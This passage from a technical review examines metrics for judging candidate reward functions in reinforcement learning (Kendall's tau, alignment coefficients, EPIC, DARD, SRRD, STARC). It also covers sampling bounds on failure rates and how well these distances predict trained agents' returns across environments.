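The second candidate ties the last three policies. It has seven concordant pairs, no discordant ones and three ties, so the formula gives 0.7. A common variant, tau-b, corrects for ties:

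τ_b = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

X is the number of pairs that tie only under the candidate, and Y is the number that tie only under the true reward. Here tau-b is 7/√(10 × 7) ≈ 0.84. For the all-zero candidate, tau-b is 0/0, which is undefined. Researchers who leave undefined results out of the average would never count this candidate's failures, so they need to report those results separately.

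Tau also depends on which policies are on the list. In the chain that requires 20 correct moves in a row, nearly all randomly drawn policies have a true return of zero, so we learn nothing about the policy that completes the chain by comparing them. Adding the optimal policies for both rewards and some partly trained agents makes the list more informative.

If policies are spread evenly in all directions, the share of discordant pairs is the angle behind STARC divided by 180 degrees, so tau measures the same thing as that angle. In the single choice between goal, waiting and fire, the true reward and the candidate that gives +0.5 for the fire are 60 degrees apart. If researchers draw policies uniformly from the triangle of all policies, a third of the pairs are discordant on average, and the expected tau is 1/3.

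### How tau can mislead

A candidate reward function can have a high tau and high regret, or a low tau and low regret. Suppose an agent chooses once among n outcomes with different true values. Each deterministic policy picks one outcome, and a candidate can rank the outcomes in any order.

Let the candidate rank all the policies correctly except that it moves the worst one to the top. This policy forms a discordant pair with each of the n − 1 others, and all other pairs stay concordant. Each discordant pair lowers P − Q by 2, so

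τ = 1 − 2(n − 1) / (n(n − 1)/2) = 1 − 4/n

With 100 policies, tau is 0.96. An agent that optimises the candidate picks the worst outcome, and its normalised regret is 1.

If the candidate keeps the best policy first and reverses the order of all the others, only the n − 1 pairs that include the best policy are concordant, so tau is 4/n − 1, or −0.96 with 100 policies. The agent still picks the best policy, so its regret is 0.

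Tau goes wrong because it gives every pair the same weight, while the behaviour of a fully optimised agent depends only on the top of the candidate's ranking. One remedy is to give more weight to pairs near the top. For example, each pair can have a weight of 1/r, where r is the rank of the higher of the two policies. The weights have to come from the candidate's ranking. If they came from the true ranking, the candidate that puts the worst policy first would score 0.975, even higher than before, because that policy is last in the true ranking and most of its pairs would count for little. With weights from the candidate's ranking, the results for 100 policies are as follows:

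| Candidate's ranking | Tau | Weighted tau | Normalised regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Worst policy moved to the top | 0.96 | 0.53 | 1 |
| Best policy first, the rest reversed | −0.96 | −0.53 | 0 |

The weights help, but the worse candidate still scores higher. Steeper weights would eventually reverse this. In the extreme, only pairs that include the candidate's top-ranked policy would count. The score would then be a form of regret measured in ranks instead of returns, because it would depend only on how many policies are truly better than that one.

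Reporting regret beside tau is simpler. Regret describes an agent that fully optimises the candidate, and tau gives some idea of what can happen to one that stops early. An average over environments is not enough for either measure. For example, an average tau of 0.9 over 100 environments could mean slight disagreement in each, or perfect agreement in 95 and complete reversal in the other five.

### Rankings that need no true reward

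Outside benchmarks, the true reward is rarely available. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) replaces it with a person's judgement. The person ranks some trajectories (records of complete runs) or probability distributions over them. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient is Kendall's tau-b between that ranking and a ranking of the same items by expected discounted return under the candidate reward. The person doesn't have to compare every pair.

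Their example concerns a self-driving car:

| Outcome | Candidate's return | Candidate's rank | Person's rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe trip | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 90% safe trip, 10% crash | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Staying parked | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Crash | −50 | 4 | 4 |

Five of the six pairs are concordant, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6 ≈ 0.67. The error makes no difference to a car that can always drive safely, but it matters for one that sometimes crashes. The candidate would rank staying parked above the gamble only if it assigned a crash a reward below −90.

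Potential shaping lowers a run's return by the potential of its first state, so it can reverse the order of two runs that start in different states and change the coefficient. Muslimani and colleagues prove that the coefficient is unaffected by all potential shaping if and only if the two items in each pair have the same distribution of start states. The proof assumes endless runs. If researchers cut runs off after 200 steps, with γ = 0.99, about 13% of the last state's potential remains in the return.

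A person can rank any runs that start alike, including runs from different environments, so the coefficient does not require a particular transition function. It can distinguish the two lever rewards if the person compares a run into the red room with one into the blue room, although no optimal agent's behaviour can distinguish them. But it tests a reward only on the runs the person has ranked. Muslimani and colleagues recommend choosing runs that differ in kind, for example by recording agents partly trained on different rewards.

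In 2026, Wang, Ou and colleagues, in *Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment*, proposed a measure that generates its own ranking, the Policy Preference Alignment Coefficient. It starts from pairs of trajectories, one preferred and one rejected:

1. From the preferred trajectories, estimate Q(s, a), the true return from taking action a in state s and then acting like the expert.
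2. Train a policy to imitate the rejected trajectories.
3. Improve this policy step by step. At each step, multiply the probability of every action by exp(Q(s, a)/α), where α controls the size of the step, and rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Keep some of the policies along the way.
4. Run each of these policies from the start state of each pair, and rank them by their return under the candidate.
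5. Correlate this ranking with the order in which the policies arose, and average the result over all pairs.

The last step uses Spearman's correlation, the ordinary correlation between two sets of ranks. It can mislead in much the same way as tau. If two rankings of n policies differ only in that the second moves the worst policy to the top, their correlation is 1 − 6/(n + 1), which is 0.94 for 100 policies but 0 for five.

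The method assumes that paired trajectories share a start state, that all the preferred ones come from a single optimal expert, and that there is only one environment. Because Q assumes that the expert takes over after the first action, a step in the third stage does not necessarily make the policy better from every state, contrary to what Wang and colleagues state.

For example, suppose an agent can leave a building for a reward of 0.5 or enter a room with two buttons, one worth 1 and the other 0. The expert enters and presses the right button. The policy being improved enters half the time and, once inside, presses the right button 1% of the time, so its return without discounting is 0.255. One step with α = 1 raises the probability of entering to 62%, but raises the probability of pressing the right button once inside to only 2.7%. The return falls to 0.205. The automatic ranking would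 still put the new policy above the old one, so even the true reward would get a lower score, because it ranks the two policies the other way.

Wang and colleagues caution that a high score validates a reward only for the situations the trajectories cover. A reward that only encodes the expert's habits, like the one in the corridor, can score perfectly until the goal moves. To test a reward across a whole class of environments, researchers would need expert trajectories from many of them.

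### What a sample can prove

A single environment in which the candidate fails refutes the claim that it works in every environment in the class. Successes can prove that claim only if the class is finite and researchers test all of it, but they can put an upper bound on how common failures are. If the candidate fails in a share p of the environments, the chance of seeing no failure in N independent draws is (1 − p)ᴺ. For p = 5% and N = 59, this is 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 4.8%. So if 59 draws produce no failure, researchers can conclude with 95% confidence that the candidate fails in fewer than about 5% of such environments.

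| Draws without a failure | Upper limit on the share of failures (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

Halving the limit takes about twice as many draws. If the candidate fails when a passage is closed, and one floor plan in 1,000 has a closed passage, then 59 draws have only a 6% chance of including such a plan.

Each draw must be a new environment. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) tests whether rewards found by an automatic search still work on a task not used in the search. With one of the rewards, agents solved the new task in none of 20 training runs, and the paper gives a two-sided 95% interval of 0 to 17% for the success rate. The 20 runs support a conclusion about this task only, and the paper acknowledges that its claim about transfer rests on a single held-out task.

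The engineer must also choose the candidate reward before drawing the environments. A reward that fails in 5% of environments has a 4.8% chance of passing 59 draws. If the engineer tests 20 such rewards, and they fail in unrelated environments, the chance that at least one passes is 63%. A reward chosen because it passed therefore needs to be tested again on a fresh sample of environments.

The limit applies only to environments drawn from the same distribution. Larian and colleagues justify teaching on one set of layouts by assuming that the training and test layouts are drawn independently from the same distribution. They note that reducing the loss in unseen environments is very difficult without any assumption about them.

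### Searching for the worst environment

When failures are rare, a search may find them faster than random sampling. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies this for training agents, but its definitions also apply to testing rewards. It calls an environment distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for a proxy reward (the paper's term for a candidate) is suboptimal under the true reward. In one example, a mouse in a maze should find a piece of cheese, which is usually in the top left corner. The proxy reward is for reaching that corner, so only mazes with the cheese elsewhere can be distinguishing.

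When the training mazes were drawn at random, the trained mouse ignored cheese outside the corner unless about 10% of the mazes were distinguishing. The alternative methods store mazes where the current agent seems to have high regret and train on those more often. In this task, they all worked when 1% of mazes were distinguishing. The most advanced method also makes random changes to the stored mazes. When it could compute the best possible return exactly, it performed well in all three of the researchers' tasks, even when only one environment in 100,000 was distinguishing.

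The search can find a revealing environment only if one is present at the start or the random changes can create one. Poor estimates of regret can also misdirect the search. In a task with keys and chests, the most advanced method did worse than random draws when it had to estimate the best return from experience.

If the true reward is known, a tester can avoid this last problem in small environments by computing regret exactly. But when a candidate has had zero regret in every environment so far, regret can't guide the search for one where it fails. STARC distance can help, because it rises before the agent's choice changes, as in the fire example.

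A failure found by a search is as conclusive as one found by a random draw. But an unsuccessful search does not give a percentage like those in the table, because the environments it tries are not independent draws. Researchers who want to know both how common failures are and how bad they can get need both random draws and a search.

### Whether random transition functions resemble real environments

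The simplest way to sample environments is to draw all transition probabilities uniformly at random. This always has a nonzero chance of finding a failure in which the candidate's only optimal policy loses true reward, because such a failure persists when the transition probabilities change slightly. However, that chance may be tiny, and environments drawn this way are unlike most real ones.

Suppose there are 100 states, half of them worth 1 and half worth 0. Under a random transition function, any action can lead to any state, and the expected reward of the next state is close to 0.5 for every action, varying between actions with a standard deviation of only about 0.05. The agent's choices hardly matter, and their effects fade after a step or two. There are also no walls, dead ends or places to stay. Several of the worst failures need such a place, as when the agent pushes against the end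 of the corridor forever or stays at the top of the ladder in *Montezuma's Revenge*, so random transition functions would almost never reveal them. Random transition functions can also expose faults that never matter in practice, such as a wrong reward for a jump between opposite corners of a building.

The environments of Yao and colleagues are more realistic but vary less. Their toy task varies only the discount factor and the chances of moving on from the first state. Their two grids vary only the discount factor and the probability that the agent moves in the intended direction, while the walls and rewards stay fixed. A generator that changes the layout, as Larian and colleagues' does, covers more of what a robot might meet. A sensible generator varies whatever is likely to differ after deployment, including start states, and its designers can add cases they consider dangerous but rare,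 such as the closed grid, by hand. A generator that varied only how often the agent slips would never close the passage to the goal, so the candidate that rewards the fire could pass the test however many environments were sampled.

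## Whether the measures predict what trained agents do

Engineers could avoid much of the work of training agents in many environments if a distance such as EPIC or STARC predicted how those agents would behave. The theorems' bounds are too loose to establish this for most real candidate reward functions, so researchers have turned to experiments.

In the basic experiment, researchers compute the distance of several candidate reward functions from the true reward, train agents on each candidate, and check whether larger distances go with lower true returns. This varies only the reward, so to find out whether the prediction holds in other environments, researchers must also train agents on the same candidates in an environment that wasn't used to compute the distances.

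### EPIC in two mazes

Gleave and colleagues ran both kinds of test in 2020, in their simulated maze where a point must get around a wall. They learned four rewards: one by fitting a network to the true reward values, one from comparisons of trajectories, and two by adversarial inverse reinforcement learning. The fifth candidate, Mirage, gives a higher reward near a rarely visited spot than at the goal.

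The researchers computed EPIC distances from moves recorded in the original maze. They then trained new agents on each reward, with nine random seeds, in that maze and in a version of it with the wall moved.

| Reward | EPIC distance, random moves | EPIC distance, random and expert moves | True return, original maze | True return, changed maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | 0.00 | −5.19 | −6.59 |
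| Fitted to true values | 0.04 | 0.03 | −5.47 | −6.30 |
| Learned from comparisons | 0.07 | 0.06 | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| Adversarial, state only | 0.57 | 0.40 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Adversarial, state and action | 0.78 | 0.89 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| Mirage | 0.02 | 0.40 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

The two learned rewards with small distances worked in both mazes, and the two with large distances failed in both. Distance and regret also fell together during reward learning. However, the distances did not predict which of the two good rewards would do better. The reward learned from comparisons was about twice as far from the true reward as the fitted one, but it led to a higher return in the changed maze, higher even than the true reward did. The experiment shows that EPIC can separate good rewards from bad ones across one change of layout, but not that it can rank the good ones.

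Mirage shows how much the result depends on the coverage distribution. Under random moves alone, its distance from the true reward was only 0.02, less than for any learned reward, yet agents trained on it failed in both mazes. The error showed up when the researchers mixed random moves with an expert's, because an agent moving this way often got around the wall and then strayed.

For the learned rewards, the choice of coverage mattered less. The state-only adversarial reward was about eight times as far from the true reward as the comparison reward was under random moves, and five times as far under expert moves. When Gleave and colleagues correlated the returns of whole runs instead, this ratio dropped from 22 under random moves to about 1.5 under expert moves.

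### DARD and SRRD

In 2022 Wulfe and colleagues tested DARD, the variant of EPIC that draws next states from a model of the environment. They used two simulated tasks. In Bouncing Balls, an agent crosses a space full of moving balls to reach a goal, and in Reacher, a robot arm reaches for a target. They repeated the whole procedure five times, from collecting data to training agents. These are the results with coverage from random actions:

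| Reward | Balls: DARD | Balls: EPIC | Balls: true return | Reacher: DARD | Reacher: EPIC | Reacher: true return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 0 | 9.6 | 0 | 0 | 82.4 |
| Shaped | 0 | 0 | 12.0 | 0 | 0 | 78.4 |
| Shaped, with noise on impossible moves | 0 | 0.64 | 12.2 | 0 | 0.53 | 83.4 |
| Network fitted to possible and impossible moves | 0.01 | 0.01 | 11.9 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 80.4 |
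| Network fitted to possible moves | 0.03 | 0.69 | 12.0 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 82.3 |
| Network trained on comparisons | 0.11 | 0.70 | 10.8 | 0.06 | 0.17 | 32.8 |

In Reacher, EPIC puts the last two rows in the wrong order. The network trained on comparisons has the smaller distance, although agents trained on that network earn 32.8 and agents trained on the other earn 82.3. Unreliable learned rewards for impossible moves seem to be the cause, because including such moves in the training data reduced the EPIC distance to 0.03.

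DARD ranks these two networks correctly, but their distances differ by only about 0.01. An engineer could not tell from those distances alone that one reward is nearly harmless and the other loses 60% of the return.

The results for Bouncing Balls show a different limit. The true reward has a distance of zero from itself, but agents trained on it did worse than agents trained on any other reward in the table. The true reward is given only near the goal, whereas the others contain or imitate shaping that guides a learner there. EPIC and DARD are designed to be unaffected by potential shaping, so they cannot predict how much it will help a limited learner.

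Wulfe and colleagues varied the reward but never changed an environment after computing the distances. This favours DARD, because the noise on impossible moves is harmless only while those moves stay impossible. They also found DARD poorly suited to the maze from the EPIC experiment, where neighbouring moves have almost the same reward.

In 2025 Nyanhongo and colleagues instead tested whether SRRD, the distance for data with many missing transitions, came out near zero, the correct value, between a reward and a shaped copy of it. They sampled transitions from each reward separately and averaged 200 trials at each level of coverage, in a 20-by-20 gridworld and a version of Bouncing Balls of the same size. SRRD approached zero with fewer transitions than DARD or EPIC. When the agent could move only to adjacent squares, the samples covered less than 10% of all conceivable transitions, and EPIC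 did hardly better than a comparison that did not remove shaping.

Their other experiment used distances to identify agents. The researchers obtained rewards from the recorded behaviour of several agents, either by inverse reinforcement learning or by a formula, and then assigned each unlabelled reward to the agent whose known rewards were closest. They did this for four kinds of reward in seven domains, including the game *StarCraft II* and hospital records. Averaged over the 28 combinations, the accuracies were:

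| Distance | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| SRRD | 73.6% |
| DARD | 70.0% |
| EPIC | 69.9% |
| Correlation without canonicalisation | 67.3% |

SRRD was significantly better than EPIC in 22 combinations and better than DARD in 24. This suggests that the distances reflect real differences between agents. But the experiment goes from behaviour to rewards, while an engineer needs to predict behaviour from rewards. Nyanhongo and colleagues did not, in either experiment, train agents on a candidate reward function and measure the resulting loss.

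### STARC in 192 random environments

Skalse and colleagues ran the largest comparison of the distances, testing 223 measures, including regret itself, in small random environments. Each environment had 32 states, four actions and a discount factor of 0.95. They made the transitions sparse, so that an action could lead to about five states on average, because otherwise the agent's choices would hardly have mattered.

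They produced the pairs of rewards as follows:

1. Draw two random rewards, R₁ and R₂. Rescale, shift or shape some of them at random.
2. Move from R₁ to R₂ in 16 equal steps, which gives 16 candidates of increasing difference.
3. Compare R₁ with each candidate.

With 16 starting pairs in each of 192 environments, this gave 49,152 comparisons. The intermediate steps are necessary because two random rewards with so many entries are almost always nearly unrelated, so nearly all distances would otherwise have been large. Even with these steps, the sample contains few pairs of nearly opposite rewards.

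For each comparison, the researchers computed an optimal policy for both rewards and averaged two normalised regrets:

regret = ½ × (loss under R₁ from following the candidate's policy + loss under the candidate from following R₁'s policy)

They then correlated this regret with each distance. When they used the L2 norm both to normalise the rewards and to measure the distance, the results were:

| What the comparison ignores | Correlation with regret |
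|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.304 |
| Scale | 0.618 |
| Scale and potential shaping (EPIC) | 0.778 |
| Scale and potential shaping (DARD) | 0.782 |
| Scale, potential shaping and S'-redistribution (STARC) | 0.856 |

The comparison predicts regret better with each kind of harmless difference it ignores. EPIC and DARD remove shaping in different ways but do almost equally well, and two other methods that remove only shaping scored 0.778 and 0.782. STARC's advantage seems to come from also ignoring redistribution. Its distance accounts for about 73% of the variance in regret, compared with about 61% for EPIC.

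The correlations also depend on the choice of norm. The gap narrows when each measure uses its best norms, with correlations of 0.873 for STARC, 0.861 for DARD and 0.830 for EPIC. The highest correlation, 0.876, came from a measure that removes only shaping but weights each transition by its probability. STARC was less sensitive to the choice of norm. It had a higher correlation than EPIC in 40 of the 42 combinations of norms, and EPIC's correlation fell to 0.052 with one combination.

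These figures are for optimal policies, which the researchers computed exactly, not for agents that learn by trial and error. The comparisons are also not fully independent, because the 16 candidates on one line share an environment and a starting reward, and any sensible distance grows along the line, as regret generally does.

The study varied both rewards and environments, but it drew new rewards for each environment and measured both distance and regret in that environment. For STARC, it therefore did not test whether a distance computed in one environment predicts regret in another. The EPIC result is more informative on this question because the version in the table does not use the transition function. Its correlation of 0.778 means that a single distance, computed without information about the environment, predicts regret fairly well in a randomly drawn environment. The correlation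 does not measure how much the regret for a given pair of rewards would vary between environments.

Skalse and colleagues also estimated STARC distances in Reacher, using sampled data and hand-written rewards. On a scale from 0 to 1, the estimates were 0.45 for a shaped copy of the true reward, 0.63 for a reward with an extra target, 0.69 for a random reward and 0.85 for the true reward's negative. The order is right, but the first distance should be 0 and the last 1. The researchers suspect that sampling noise inflated the estimates, since the calculation sums absolute values. Estimates like these can rank candidate rewards, but an engineer could not use them in a regret bound. The researchers varied only the reward in this test and trained no agents on the candidates.

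### Rewards written by language models

*A BIRD's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (October 2026) reports a much less encouraging result for EPIC. It compares systems in which a language model writes a reward as code, an algorithm trains a policy on it, and the model revises the code based on the results. Each benchmark task has a reference reward, written by the task's designers, that the language model does not see.

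The researchers ran four such systems for five rounds, with ten seeds per task. The tasks were the ten robot-arm tasks of a suite called MT10 and four tasks in the MuJoCo physics simulator, such as making a simulated cheetah run. After each round, they measured the EPIC distance between the best reward so far in that round and the reference:

| | MT10 | MuJoCo |
|---|---|---|
| Typical distance for random rewards | 0.65 | 0.74 |
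| Average distance for the systems' rewards | 0.2 to 0.3 | 0.3 to 0.45 |
| Rank correlation between distance and benchmark score | −0.08 | +0.08 |

The systems' rewards were much closer to the reference than random rewards were, but their distance from it was almost unrelated to the trained policies' scores. Correlations on individual tasks went as high as 0.4 and as low as −0.4. On MT10, the distance fell significantly between the first and last rounds of revision in only one of 40 combinations of system and task, and rose in ten.

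The paper does not explain the missing correlation, but its design suggests several reasons. One is that the reference differs from the true reward. On MT10, the benchmark score is the share of runs in which the robot succeeds at some point, while the reference gives points at every step for reaching, grasping and placing. A candidate that rewards a different way of completing the task can be far from the reference and still produce a perfect score. Even a valid regret bound would limit only the loss in reference return, not the drop in success rate.

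A reference reward can also fail to reflect what people want. In the same paper's separate tasks with simulated humanoid robots, nine of 67 trained policies earned more than 75% of the reference reward for walking or crawling. Two of the researchers watched the results and judged all nine unnatural. A script that made the robot hop while facing backwards earned a comparable reward. A candidate reward at a distance of zero from such a reference would have the same faults.

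Narrow coverage is another likely reason. The 1,024 transitions for each comparison came from policies that were already competent. Two rewards can match on everything a competent robot does but differ on the clumsy moves a learner makes before it has found the object. Similarly narrow coverage hid the error in Mirage. The researchers also used only 128 samples to remove shaping, which adds noise to the distances.

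The results also depend on the training algorithm. For MT10 and MuJoCo, the researchers deliberately chose a modest one with default settings, because a stronger one solves several MT10 tasks under almost any reasonable reward. The score therefore reflects how well a limited learner does when trained on a given reward. As in Bouncing Balls, much of that performance may depend on shaping, which EPIC ignores.

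Finally, the sample leaves out most of the bad rewards. In one round on a button-pressing task, the language model wrote eight rewards, and the policies trained on them succeeded between 0% and 89% of the time. Keeping only the best reward from each round excludes the 0% result. On six of the ten MT10 tasks, existing systems already score close to the maximum, so there is little variation to predict. Correlations usually shrink when a sample's range is this narrow.

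The study of random environments had none of these limitations. It compared candidates with the true reward, weighted all transitions equally, used optimal policies and included candidates ranging from close matches to unrelated rewards. Its correlation of 0.778 is therefore compatible with the near-zero correlations for language models' rewards. Together with the maze experiment, these results suggest that EPIC can help an engineer discard plainly wrong rewards but is of little use for choosing among plausible ones. To find out which limitation matters most, researchers could repeat the language-model analysis with all the rewards from each round and a mixture of competent and random behaviour.

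*A BIRD's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* covers many tasks, but the systems write a separate reward for each. The EPIC analysis varies the reward within each task and never moves a reward to a changed environment.

### Measures based on rankings of behaviour

The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient replaces the true reward with a person's ranking of runs. In 2025, Muslimani and colleagues tested whether it helps people choose rewards. Eleven reinforcement learning practitioners selected rewards for Hungry-Thirsty, a small test problem for which practitioners have often designed faulty rewards. In one condition they saw only the reward functions, and in another they also saw each function's coefficient.

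With the coefficient, participants were 41% more successful at selecting rewards that produced well-performing policies. They also reported a mental workload lower by a factor of 1.5, and nine of the 11 (82%) preferred having the coefficient. These differences were statistically significant, but the sample was small, and the 95% confidence interval for the 82% figure runs from about 48% to 98%. The result is indirect evidence that the coefficient predicts behaviour, since people who relied on it ended up with better policies. It comes from a single domain, so it does not show whether the chosen rewards would have worked in another.

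In September 2026, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used the coefficient to evaluate rewards that they had specified without sampling the environment. They assumed that a good ranking leads to good behaviour, so their study does not test the coefficient's predictions.

Wang and colleagues tested their Policy Preference Alignment Coefficient, which ranks policies automatically, in gridworlds and control tasks. Because the coefficient assumes a single environment, a high score in one of these tasks is weak evidence about a changed version of that task.

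### Which measures researchers have tested across environments

Of these experiments, only the EPIC maze study computed distances in one environment and trained agents on the same rewards in another. It changed only the position of a wall and tested five candidate rewards. The study of random environments supports EPIC more broadly but less directly, because it tested each pair of rewards in only one environment. No comparable experiment tests DARD, SRRD, STARC or the two alignment coefficients in a changed environment.

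Researchers can also test a reward directly in many settings instead of computing a distance. GARDEN, from October 2026, tests one reward program on held-out scenarios. The same reward has to work in every scenario, so this tests universal effectiveness itself over a family of tasks. Success supports the reward only for scenarios like those in the family and for learners like the one that produced the policies. It also does not show whether a measure that takes less compute could have predicted the outcome.

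The random environments of Skalse and colleagues would be a good place to look for such a measure. They have only 32 states each, so a computer can find optimal policies quickly. Researchers could test each pair of rewards in all 192 environments instead of one, then check how well the pair's EPIC distance, or its STARC distance in a single environment, predicts the average and worst regret in the others.
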